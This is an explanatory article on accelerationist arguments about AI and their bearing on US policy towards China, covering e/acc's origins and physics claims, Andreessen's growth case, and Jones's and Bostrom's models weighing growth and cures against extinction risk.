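# Accelerationist arguments about AI and US policy towards China

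## What accelerationism means, and how AI became a contest with China

Accelerationism, in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), is the view that AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it down. People hold this view for different reasons. Some think technological growth is good in itself. Others want the medicines and economic growth AI could bring, or want the United States to build the most powerful systems before China does. Some executives and officials mainly want the world to buy American technology, and a few people think moving fast now is safer. Many of these people would not call themselves accelerationists. Their reasons matter most on China policy, because someone who wants speed for its own sake and someone who wants it in order to beat China can agree about AI bills in California but disagree about whether to sell China chips.

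### Where the word comes from

Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010 as a criticism of a group of French writers of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. According to e-flux's summary of Noys's account, these writers replied that one should break through the barrier by turning capitalism against itself.

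Nick Land brought this line of thought to computers. He taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he, Sadie Plant, Mark Fisher and others formed a collective in 1995 called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and dance music. Land described capitalism as a runaway process in which markets and machines speed each other up, and he wrote without regret about intelligence leaving humans behind. The collective fell apart in the early 2000s, but people kept reading its work. In May 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism that would use the automation and infrastructure capitalism has built to move beyond capitalism. Land's own branch, on the right, did not want to move beyond it.

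In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defined the original accelerationism as a cultural movement that embraces technology in order to "punch through to a postcapitalist future", and found very few people who still fit that description. He thought the left branch had cooled while the right branch had lasted. He found the word still in use among violent far-right extremists, who apply it to attacks meant to hasten social collapse (a usage with no bearing on AI policy), and in the upper levels of the technology business.

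The business version of accelerationism began in May 2022, when a Twitter user under the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. He later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement. Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked in physics. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argued that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that life, intelligence and markets are all such arrangements, and that people should help the process along. In a footnote, Beff credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Their doctrine replaces the postcapitalist future with a market that never stops growing.

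The name is a jab at effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. That quarrel explains much of e/acc's early success. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at first, many of them AI researchers. Technologists who found this timid could now identify with e/acc, and some of them put the label beside their names online. The New Atlantis counts Garry Tan, who runs the start-up school Y Combinator, among the movement's admirers, along with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen had joined the founders for a public conversation in March; in the transcript, diyhpl.us'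 *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Beff recalls that the group first bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. When Andreessen published a manifesto in October, he listed Nick Land among its "patron saints". Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto* condemned the choice.

Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a hostile but useful account, reduces the practical disagreement between the two camps to the size of the risk and the role of the state. Verdon put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or near zero. The other side thought it high enough to justify government control of the leading projects. Most accelerationists expected such control to do harm even if the danger were real, and preferred many competing systems, openly released, to keep one another in check.

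In its wider sense, accelerationism concerns only the pace of AI development and doesn't depend on beliefs about thermodynamics. A senator who votes against an AI bill because it might help China is an accelerationist in this sense.

### The technical terms

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text. To train one, a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output is good. This takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *Compute* means those chips and the time spent on them, and each use of the finished model requires more of it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, and newer models soon overtake it.

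Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, alter it and run it, and its developer cannot recall the copies. *Distillation* can copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The international dispute is over distilling a rival's model without permission.

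*Export controls* are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. They restrict compute most effectively, because chips are physical objects that have to cross a border. A chip shortage makes it more expensive to train a model from scratch, which makes distillation and other developers' open weights more valuable to those who lack chips.

Other terms describe systems that do not exist yet, or whose arrival is disputed. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. People define these terms differently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses AGI for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform, which, read strictly, includes manual work as well.

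*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. The case for its importance is that progress today is limited by the number of human researchers and the hours they can work. Once AI systems do most of the research, each generation would help build the next, and that limit would disappear. Chips and electricity would still run short, although AI might ease the shortages by designing better chips. Amadori and colleagues describe the conclusion many strategists draw, which is that whoever automates AI research first, even by a narrow margin, will pull steadily further ahead.

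A little arithmetic shows why a lead of months could matter so much on this view. Suppose that ability, on some agreed scale, doubles every year. A developer six months ahead is then about 1.4 times as capable as the one behind. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same six months would be worth a factor of 64. (Nobody has such a scale, and nobody knows whether progress would really speed up that much. The sum only shows how the reasoning works.)

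A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that the first developer of superintelligence would gain one the "dominance doctrine", and point out that it also assumes the system's owners could keep it under control. People who reject that assumption expect everyone to lose the race, possibly by dying. A third group expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without giving any country a final victory, much as earlier technologies did. They think *adoption*, the spread of AI into use across an economy, matters more than when somebody builds the best model.

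### How the contest began

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The fullest account of what followed, though a critical one, is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model good enough to alarm Washington. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 showed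 that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump was right to revoke the order. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that summer, opened with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". In September 2026 the debate turned to whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. The Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

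US officials still spoke of a race with China after the presidency changed in 2025, but they meant something different by it. After ChatGPT, Biden's advisers increasingly feared that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would dominate for good, so they treated chips as a chokepoint. Several of Trump's advisers did not believe this. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the belief that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". The case for denying China chips is weaker if AGI is far off, and Sacks accordingly described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The *American AI stack* is American chips, cloud services, models and applications, sold together as the world's standard. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, took the same view and called export controls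 "misguided".

Transformer presents much of this as a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, told senators that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. The year before, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman had warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. But a commercial motive does not make a claim about China false, and the article acknowledges that some people making these claims are sincere. There are interests on the other side too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for work at two of the research institutes that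 shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

### Five reasons for speed

The table lists the main reasons people give for wanting AI to move fast, each in its pure form. *Pacing*, in the fourth row, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, without stopping development. *Preemption*, in the last row, means federal law or action that overrides state AI laws.

| Reason for speed | What speed is for | What would count as winning | Rules at home | Dealings with China |
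|---|---|---|---|---|
| In itself | The growth of intelligence and civilisation, in whatever form | Nothing final: a civilisation that keeps growing and using more energy | As few as possible; many competing developers and open release | No national enemy follows from the doctrine, which opposes central control in any country |
| For its benefits | Cures, higher productivity, cheap access to expertise | The benefits come sooner and reach more people | Clear away rules that delay useful products; build power plants and data centres | A secondary matter, unless rivalry puts the benefits at risk |
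| For decisive advantage | Reaching superintelligence before China | A lead that no rival can close | Nothing that slows the leading laboratories; state help with energy, compute and security | Withhold chips, then bargain from strength |
| For safety | Keeping careful developers in front, and building defences before dangerous abilities spread | A lead long enough to spend part of it on precautions | Testing and security rules are acceptable, and so is pacing if the lead allows it | Withhold chips to protect the lead; talk about shared dangers |
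| For market share | Making American technology the world's standard | Most countries run on the American AI stack | Light and uniform, with preemption of state laws | Compete for customers in other countries; sell China some chips, so that its developers go on depending on American ones |

People rarely fit a single row. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fits the third almost entirely. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy capacity to beat China. Amodei is harder to place. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, he proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and offer them a share of the benefits in return for democratic reform. That proposal belongs with decisive advantage, but two years later he called for pacing, or slower development, which belongs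 with safety.

Andreessen has used more of the arguments in the table than almost anyone. In a June 2023 essay he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). The essay ended with a call to drive American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance" and the words "We win, they lose" (Guzman, 2023). "Dominance" there could mean a decisive advantage or a very large market share. Four months later he published the manifesto with the patron saints. It praises speed for its own sake, describing a "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation that "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward" (Fortune, 2023). It also defends speed for its benefits, saying that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He was still emphasizing the benefits in June 2026, when he discussed productivity, health care and education with Navin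 Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. According to the summary of their conversation in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blamed regulation, policy choices and poor infrastructure for many of the biggest delays. The summary also lists competition with China and export controls among the topics discussed.

As long as the question is domestic, these reasons all support less regulation. A believer in the techno-capital machine, a patient waiting for a drug and a China hawk could all have opposed SB 1047, a bill California's legislature considered in 2024 that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against the bill. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

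Andreessen's case for technology and growth does not by itself imply that the US should beat China. The techno-capital machine is not tied to any country, and a cure discovered in Shanghai saves as many lives as one discovered in Boston. To conclude "We win, they lose", Andreessen needs a further premise, which he gives in the 2023 essay. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary, he believes that China sees AI as a means of authoritarian control over its population and intends to spread that system across the world. This is a factual claim about Chinese intentions, and a person could doubt it while accepting everything else Andreessen says about technology and growth.

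## Speed as a good in itself: effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism argues for speed without any premise about China. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases its argument on the physics of heat and a theorem about evolution. Verdon, the essay's Beff, also founded a start-up, Extropic, based on this physics. It aims to build AI hardware that exploits the thermodynamics of systems far from equilibrium, and had raised $14.1 million by December 2023, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a friendly introduction to the movement.

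### From heat to free markets

A system stays out of equilibrium as long as energy keeps passing through it, as sunlight passes through a leaf. Beff argues that matter in such a system rearranges itself to absorb more *free energy* (energy that can do work) and turn it into *entropy* (roughly, disorder). The physicist Jeremy England named this process *dissipative adaptation*. Beff takes it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing energy. On his view, living things replicate because more copies use more energy, and evolution by natural selection is a special case of the same principle. Intelligence is another special case, and it works faster than evolution because an animal that can recognise patterns finds new food within its own lifetime.

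Beff then extends the argument from organisms to companies and states, calling them "meta-organisms" because each is made up of many agents. Under capitalism they compete for resources, which tend to go to the ones that are useful to civilisation at large. Capitalism therefore finds energy and puts it to use for a civilisation, as intelligence does for an animal.

Beff also argues against heavy regulation. He says that officials work from crude models of a chaotic system, and that information loses accuracy as it travels up a hierarchy. Even a government that could see everything, through a "CCP-style panopticon" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), would fail in his view, because it would still have to reduce what it saw to models simple enough for people to understand. He adds that a hierarchy breaks down if the people at the top become corrupt, and that competition among many different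 actors avoids these problems. He cites a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which ties the speed of improvement in a population to the amount of variety in it, to argue that heavy regulation slows progress by reducing variety. People should instead, he argues, have "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and hurry it towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

### What England's physics shows

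England made his name with a result about the cost of copying. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a minimum amount of heat that anything must release when it makes a copy of itself. The minimum rises if the copying is fast and if the copy is durable. One of his examples is a strand of RNA that copies itself in an hour and lasts about four years before falling apart. In a case this simple the formula is short:

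heat released ≥ RT × ln(lifetime ÷ copying time)

R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. For the RNA strand, the minimum heat release is about 7 kilocalories per mole. Experiments suggest that the reaction releases about 10, so the strand can copy itself this way, and fairly efficiently. DNA lasts far longer, about 30 million years by England's figures, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole. The reaction cannot supply that much, so DNA could not copy itself in this way at that speed. England also estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium releases less than three times its theoretical minimum.

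This is a lower bound, so it doesn't imply that matter tends to dissipate as much heat as possible. In England's own comparison, the molecule that has to release less heat is the one that can replicate. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived the underlying relation by a different route and judged that it rested on serious physical ideas. He took it to mean that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the *potential* to grow faster.

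Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, doubts that even England's bound applies to real replicators. England's derivation assumes that a replicator can decay into its original ingredients by exactly reversing its construction. Kolchinsky extended the bound from a single replicator to a population of any size and found that the heat required per copy rises with the logarithm of the population, without limit. No physical replicator could meet that requirement, so he concludes that nothing can have both a fixed growth rate per head and a fixed rate of decay back into its ingredients. Real organisms decay into waste products instead, so their growth and decay are separate processes, and no universal law connects the heat to their rates.

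Beff's argument depends more on a second paper, which covers adaptation in general and does not require anything to copy itself. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) imagined a collection of particles that an outside force keeps pushing, and asked which of two future arrangements is more likely. They concluded that an arrangement is more likely if it can be realised in many microscopic ways, and if no high energy barriers separate it from the starting point. If two arrangements are equal in both respects, the one that absorbs and sheds more energy as it forms is more likely, provided that it does so reliably.

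In the paper's toy example of the mechanism, a particle sits in the middle of three wells, with equal barriers on its left and right. Without an outside force, it is equally likely to hop either way. When a force makes the left-hand well and its barrier rise and fall together, the particle can hop left much more easily at the low point of each cycle, and each such hop releases heat. If the barriers are normally six times the typical thermal energy, a leftward hop is about twenty times as likely as a rightward one at that point. So the particle drifts left, releasing heat as it does.

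But this tendency holds only "all things equal", which is seldom the case. The number of arrangements and the height of the barriers can easily outweigh the heat term. Perunov and colleagues add that a system can also generate a great deal of heat by cycling through the same arrangements, without moving towards a new one. They state outright that their theory does not predict that systems maximise average dissipation.

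England did encourage broader readings of his work. Strange Notions' *The Appropriate Reaction to a Physical Theory of Life* quotes him as saying that "you might call Darwinian evolution a special case of a more general phenomenon", which is close to what Beff says. He was more careful in print, proposing only in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015) that the mechanism "may be applicable" to a broad class of systems. He also warned there that dissipation need not keep rising, and that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

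Other assessments are less favourable. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls the idea "still somewhat controversial". *The world beyond physics* (2022) finds it elegant but leaves open whether real organisms behave this way. According to a review in Inference, there appears to be no general quantity that systems far from equilibrium maximise or minimise. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) points out that a maximum-entropy principle is incomplete until it specifies whether it means the entropy of the organised system, the entropy of its energy source, or the total.

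*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, is the most direct test of e/acc's use of England. It accepts England's derivation and examines what it can predict. Mercury takes in roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth does, and radiates it away again, yet it is lifeless. The difference lies in chemistry and temperature, which enter the equation through terms that nobody can calculate for a planet. The observable universe doesn't meet the theory's conditions, since no known outside force feeds energy into it. If producing entropy were the goal, life would be a poor way to pursue it. A single merger of two small black holes creates more entropy than a civilisation using all the light of the Milky Way would produce in many times the present age of the universe. A civilisation that stopped one such merger to protect an inhabited planet would prevent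 more entropy than it could ever produce.

A commenter replied that the post had picked unfavourable systems, and that England's theory requires only that structure be favoured in some places. That is fair, and the post's author concedes that life may maximise entropy production on a planet, as far as its starting conditions allow. But Beff's argument requires a bias towards "greater and smarter civilizations" across the universe, and England's physics doesn't support one at that scale.

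### Fisher's theorem, with numbers

In Fisher's theorem, *fitness* means how fast a type multiplies. *Variance* measures how widely the types differ: it is the average of the squared distances from the mean. For a population that reproduces in separate generations, *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) gives the relation as

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

Suppose that two kinds of firm each have half of a market. One kind stays the same size from year to year, and the other grows by 20 per cent. Their growth factors are 1.0 and 1.2, so the mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. The formula gives an increase of 0.009. After a year the faster firms have about 55 per cent of the market, and the mean growth factor is 1.109. Now suppose that one kind shrinks by 20 per cent a year and the other grows by 40 per cent. The mean is still 1.1, but the variance is 0.09,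 and the mean rises by 0.082, nine times as much. The truth in Beff's claim is that selection works faster when there is more variation, and that once the better type has taken over, improvement stops until somebody tries something new.

The theorem doesn't show that more variety is always better, however. Whether suppressing variety helps depends on which varieties are suppressed. If the slow firms in the first market shrank by 80 per cent a year instead, the factors would be 0.2 and 1.2, and the variance would jump to 0.25. The mean would improve faster than in either of the other markets, from 0.7 to 1.06, but it would still be below the first market's original starting mean of 1.1. A rule that closed down the shrinking firms would remove all the variance and raise the mean to 1.2 at once.

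The theorem also has strict conditions. According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, there must be no mutation, the population must be infinitely large, and only the variance from the genes' separate, additive effects counts. The paper adds that these assumptions "are generally not satisfied". The assumption of an infinite population matters a good deal for dangerous technology, because no single experiment can wipe out an infinite population. If one variety of AI could do irreversible harm to everyone, there would be no varieties left for selection to choose among.

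Fisher himself thought his theorem described only part of evolution. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) explains that it covers only the part of the change in fitness that selection causes while the environment stays fixed. The environment usually gets worse at the same time, partly because competitors are improving too, and Fisher thought the total change in fitness was usually close to zero. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) adds that he considered these other changes too unpredictable to allow any theory of evolution's long-run path. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) concludes that variance "may not cause 'progress' in the sense of increased mean fitness", although it does cause change.

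*Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems* (2026) is about as close to e/acc's cosmology as the scientific literature gets, since it traces rising energy dissipation from molecules to technological societies. But it attributes each new level to cooperation among the systems below, as when cells joined to form bodies and animals joined to form societies. A body also controls its cells, and a cell that multiplies without restraint is a cancer.

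Beff's case against central control is stronger without Fisher. It can rest on Friedrich Hayek's respectable 1945 argument that planners cannot gather or use all the knowledge scattered through an economy. That argument applies well to a ministry that tries to decide which AI products people should want. It has less force against a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, because the regulator does not have to predict the economy to enforce it.

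### Objections and replies

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour whatever captures the most energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. A reader made this point beneath Beff's essay with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that it is the will of the universe for her body to return its nutrients to the soil.

E/acc supporters sometimes answer that values are subject to selection too. They argue that cultures that value growth outlast those that don't, so people's ideas of what is right converge over time on what succeeds. This may be a correct prediction of which values will be common in a thousand years, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to hold them now, just as the success of a conquering empire doesn't show that conquest is right.

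Another answer is that resistance is futile. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". But if nothing can stop it, it doesn't need a movement to defend it or a campaign against regulation. The LessWrong post compares the situation to that of a person thrown out of an aeroplane, who has no choice about obeying gravity. The sensible reply is that people can still affect how fast the process reaches its fixed destination, and Beff says the goal is to accelerate it. This is consistent, but if people can choose how fast to go, they need a reason to choose speed that doesn't rest on inevitability.

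Beff also offers a more ordinary argument than the will of the universe. A civilisation that tries to stay as it is will eventually fail, and one confined to a single planet can reach only a tiny share of the available energy, so intelligence must spread if it is to last. Many people who have never heard of dissipative adaptation would agree, and so might someone who fears AI. But if the aim is for intelligence to last, losing a few decades to caution matters very little compared with a mistake that wipes it out.

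Beff says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that some of its members, Beff included, consider themselves post-humanists. On this view, minds will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. The essay addresses the worry that those minds might not be conscious by claiming that "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. It gives no evidence for this, and neither England nor Fisher mentions consciousness.

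The founders say they care about people. According to The New Atlantis, both Beff and bayeslord have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and bayeslord called it "valuable" reliability engineering. There is no reason to doubt them, but their doctrine doesn't require this concern. If a machine civilisation displaced humanity and then captured more energy, that would be an improvement by the standard of the *Notes*, and the founders would have to object on some other ground. According to Turing Church, Verdon describes e/acc as a framework that others can fork, as programmers fork code, and a fork could include concern for humans. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version that puts defence first.

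Some critics think the physics deserves less credit. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* regards the science as a veneer that wealthy technologists use to justify what they already planned to do. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), written by a long-standing commentator on accelerationism, dismisses e/acc as rebranded market optimism. These critics may be right about why the doctrine spread, but its errors don't depend on its supporters' wealth or motives.

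### Land's version

In Nick Land's writing, humans are raw material for the growth of capitalism and AI, and never benefit from it. *Machinic Desire* (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. *Meltdown*, from the mid-1990s, opens with the Earth captured by a "technocapital singularity", a phrase that also appears in Beff's essay, and predicts that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

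He also had little patience for movements that tell people what they ought to do. In a comment that Xenogothic's *How Green Was My Velocity* (2019) reproduces, he wrote, as Outsideness, that "Accelerationism was meant to raze all of this moral exhortation". E/acc is full of it. Beff wanted an ideology in which engineers are heroes, and its followers urge one another to build.

Land's position is easier to defend than effective accelerationism in one respect. He describes a process he thinks is happening and doesn't promise that it will be good for us, so he doesn't need to argue from what is to what ought to be. But he also offers no policy advice, and someone who wants humanity to survive can accept his whole description and treat it as a warning.

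### What follows for China

Because e/acc's premises favour no nation, a Chinese company that finds a cheaper way to train a model contributes as much to progress as an American one would. By e/acc's standards, DeepSeek did the right thing when it published the weights of R1. The essay also suggests going beyond existing countries to an archipelago of "network states", online communities with their own rules that compete for members and capital.

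The same premises support publishing research and model weights, because more people can then experiment with them. Some of those people will be in China, and effective accelerationism gives no reason to object to that. The premises are also an argument against export controls, which let a government decide who may compete and with what equipment. They are an even stronger argument against a single national project to build superintelligence, which would put the most important technology of the age under one hierarchy.

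In practice, e/acc has attracted people who want America to win. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the defence software company Palantir, interviewed Verdon for his podcast *American Optimist*. His show notes for the episode, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, present e/acc as a way to inspire a cultural and technological "renaissance in the West". E/acc's hostility to central control is the most likely link between the doctrine and this politics. China's ruling party censors, surveils and directs on a scale no Western government attempts. If such control stifles progress, a world under Chinese leadership would progress more slowly, so anyone who wants progress should want the United States ahead.

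This step is weaker than it looks, because Beff brings up the Chinese panopticon to argue that it cannot work. If total surveillance is "doomed to failure" as a way of steering a civilisation, then China is handicapping itself, and an e/acc supporter should not worry much about the competition. Beff says adaptive systems win only on "sufficiently long timescales", so a centralised state could get ahead for a while. But a temporary Chinese lead would be a disaster only if China could make it permanent. Such a decisive strategic advantage is hard to reconcile with a theory in which no hierarchy can hold down an adaptive system for long.

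The e/acc argument favours decentralisation in any country. China has many competing AI companies, and several of them publish their weights. If Washington responded by concentrating its best models in two or three laboratories under government supervision, e/acc's premises would begin to favour China. Land had already linked acceleration with China. He wrote in *Meltdown* that "Neo-China arrives from the future", and he later went to live in Shanghai. He wanted capitalism to accelerate, and he didn't assume that it needed a liberal democracy to do so.

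A supporter can also object to the panopticon simply because it is bad for the people who live under it. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead, and it doesn't depend on any theorem. But anyone who accepts it values those people's lives apart from how much energy their civilisation captures, and so has to ask whether acceleration at home is bad for the people who live with it.

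## Speed for what it brings: growth, cures and the cost of delay

Most people who want AI to move fast want to be richer and to have treatments for diseases that doctors can't cure, and their case doesn't rest on a theory of the universe. In their view, slow progress harms the people who die or stay poor while they wait, so anyone who proposes a delay has to show that it would prevent something worse. This argument is easier to quantify than e/acc's thermodynamic one, and an economist and a philosopher have put numbers on it.

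### Andreessen's case

*Why AI Will Save the World*, the June 2023 essay in which Andreessen wrote "We win, they lose", also argues for AI on grounds unrelated to China. According to SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023), he argued that AI would extend human abilities and solve many of humanity's long-standing problems. Shin (2023), in Fortune, summed up the promise as shared wealth and "super productivity".

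Andreessen (2023) made the argument more sharply that October in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He counts three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He concludes that only technology can keep growth going, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He calls AI a universal problem solver, and lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death it could fix. He therefore argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder".

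Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. In 1973 Richard Nixon proposed building a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that developers should show a technology is safe before anyone uses it. He is right that caution can do unnoticed harm, because people don't see the benefits they would have had from plants that were never built.

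The word "murder" is much harder to defend. By that standard, a government that spends money on roads instead of cancer research is a murderer. People would also have to answer for every death their haste causes, not only those their caution allows. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* complained that Andreessen was fighting a strawman, because most reasonable people already like technology in the abstract. The manifesto never weighs the lives that would be lost to a delay against the lives it might save.

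### How much danger is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does weigh them. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance each year of ending human existence, and asks how long a society should run it. (He says the risk figure is completely made up.) Another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by a tenth, but it also stakes one per cent of everything their lives are worth. So the society should carry on as long as

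value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10. For the left-hand side, Jones divides the value of a year of American life, about $250,000, by a year's consumption, about $40,000, which gives roughly 6. Since 6 is less than 10, the society should switch the AI on. But as people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them, and they will give up more dollars to stay alive. The left-hand side therefore rises, and when it reaches 10 the society should switch the AI off.

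Economists use the letter γ (gamma) for how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Income multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
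| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones gives the rows for γ = 1, 2 and 3. The row for γ = 1.5 is calculated from his formula and is included because the blog post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts people's measured γ at around 1.5.

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. With γ at 2, Jones's numbers imply that an average American life today scores 6 and a life of unlimited wealth scores 7. Someone with those preferences would refuse a gamble on unlimited wealth if the chance of death were more than one in seven.

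The answer is also very sensitive to the risk. At 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the right-hand side of the rule falls to 5, which is already below 6, so the society should never start, whichever γ in the table it has. With γ at 1, doubling this made-up number cuts the recommended period of AI use from forty years to zero. Jones doesn't claim to have settled the question, but he shows that a promise of growth justifies a large gamble only for people who still value extra money when they are already very rich.

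Growth might also pay for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Aschenbrenner, from before *Situational Awareness*, in which a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year. Faster growth can still reduce the total danger in his model, because people take less time to become rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

Jones makes an exception to his caution if AI lengthens lives. That benefit, he says, is "in the same units" as the risk, and extra years don't lose value the way extra money does, so cures can justify dangers that higher incomes can't.

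### Bostrom's patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds his argument on that exception. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the idea that AI might destroy humanity, so his paper on the benefits of haste attracted attention. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in a dangerous operation but will die a little later without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

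He counts only the interests of people who are alive now. On average they have about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, which works out at a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, today is better as long as

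(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Of course people can also wait, and safety research may reduce the risk while they do. But some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date can be rearranged into a rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

(death rate now − death rate after) ÷ (death rate now + speed of safety progress)

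Bostrom assumes a death rate of 1/40 a year now and 1/1,400 a year after superintelligence. The second column below comes from this rule, and the waiting times come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
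| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the first row, where safety research makes little progress, Bostrom's patient should accept a 69 per cent chance of dying in surgery, because waiting gains almost nothing.

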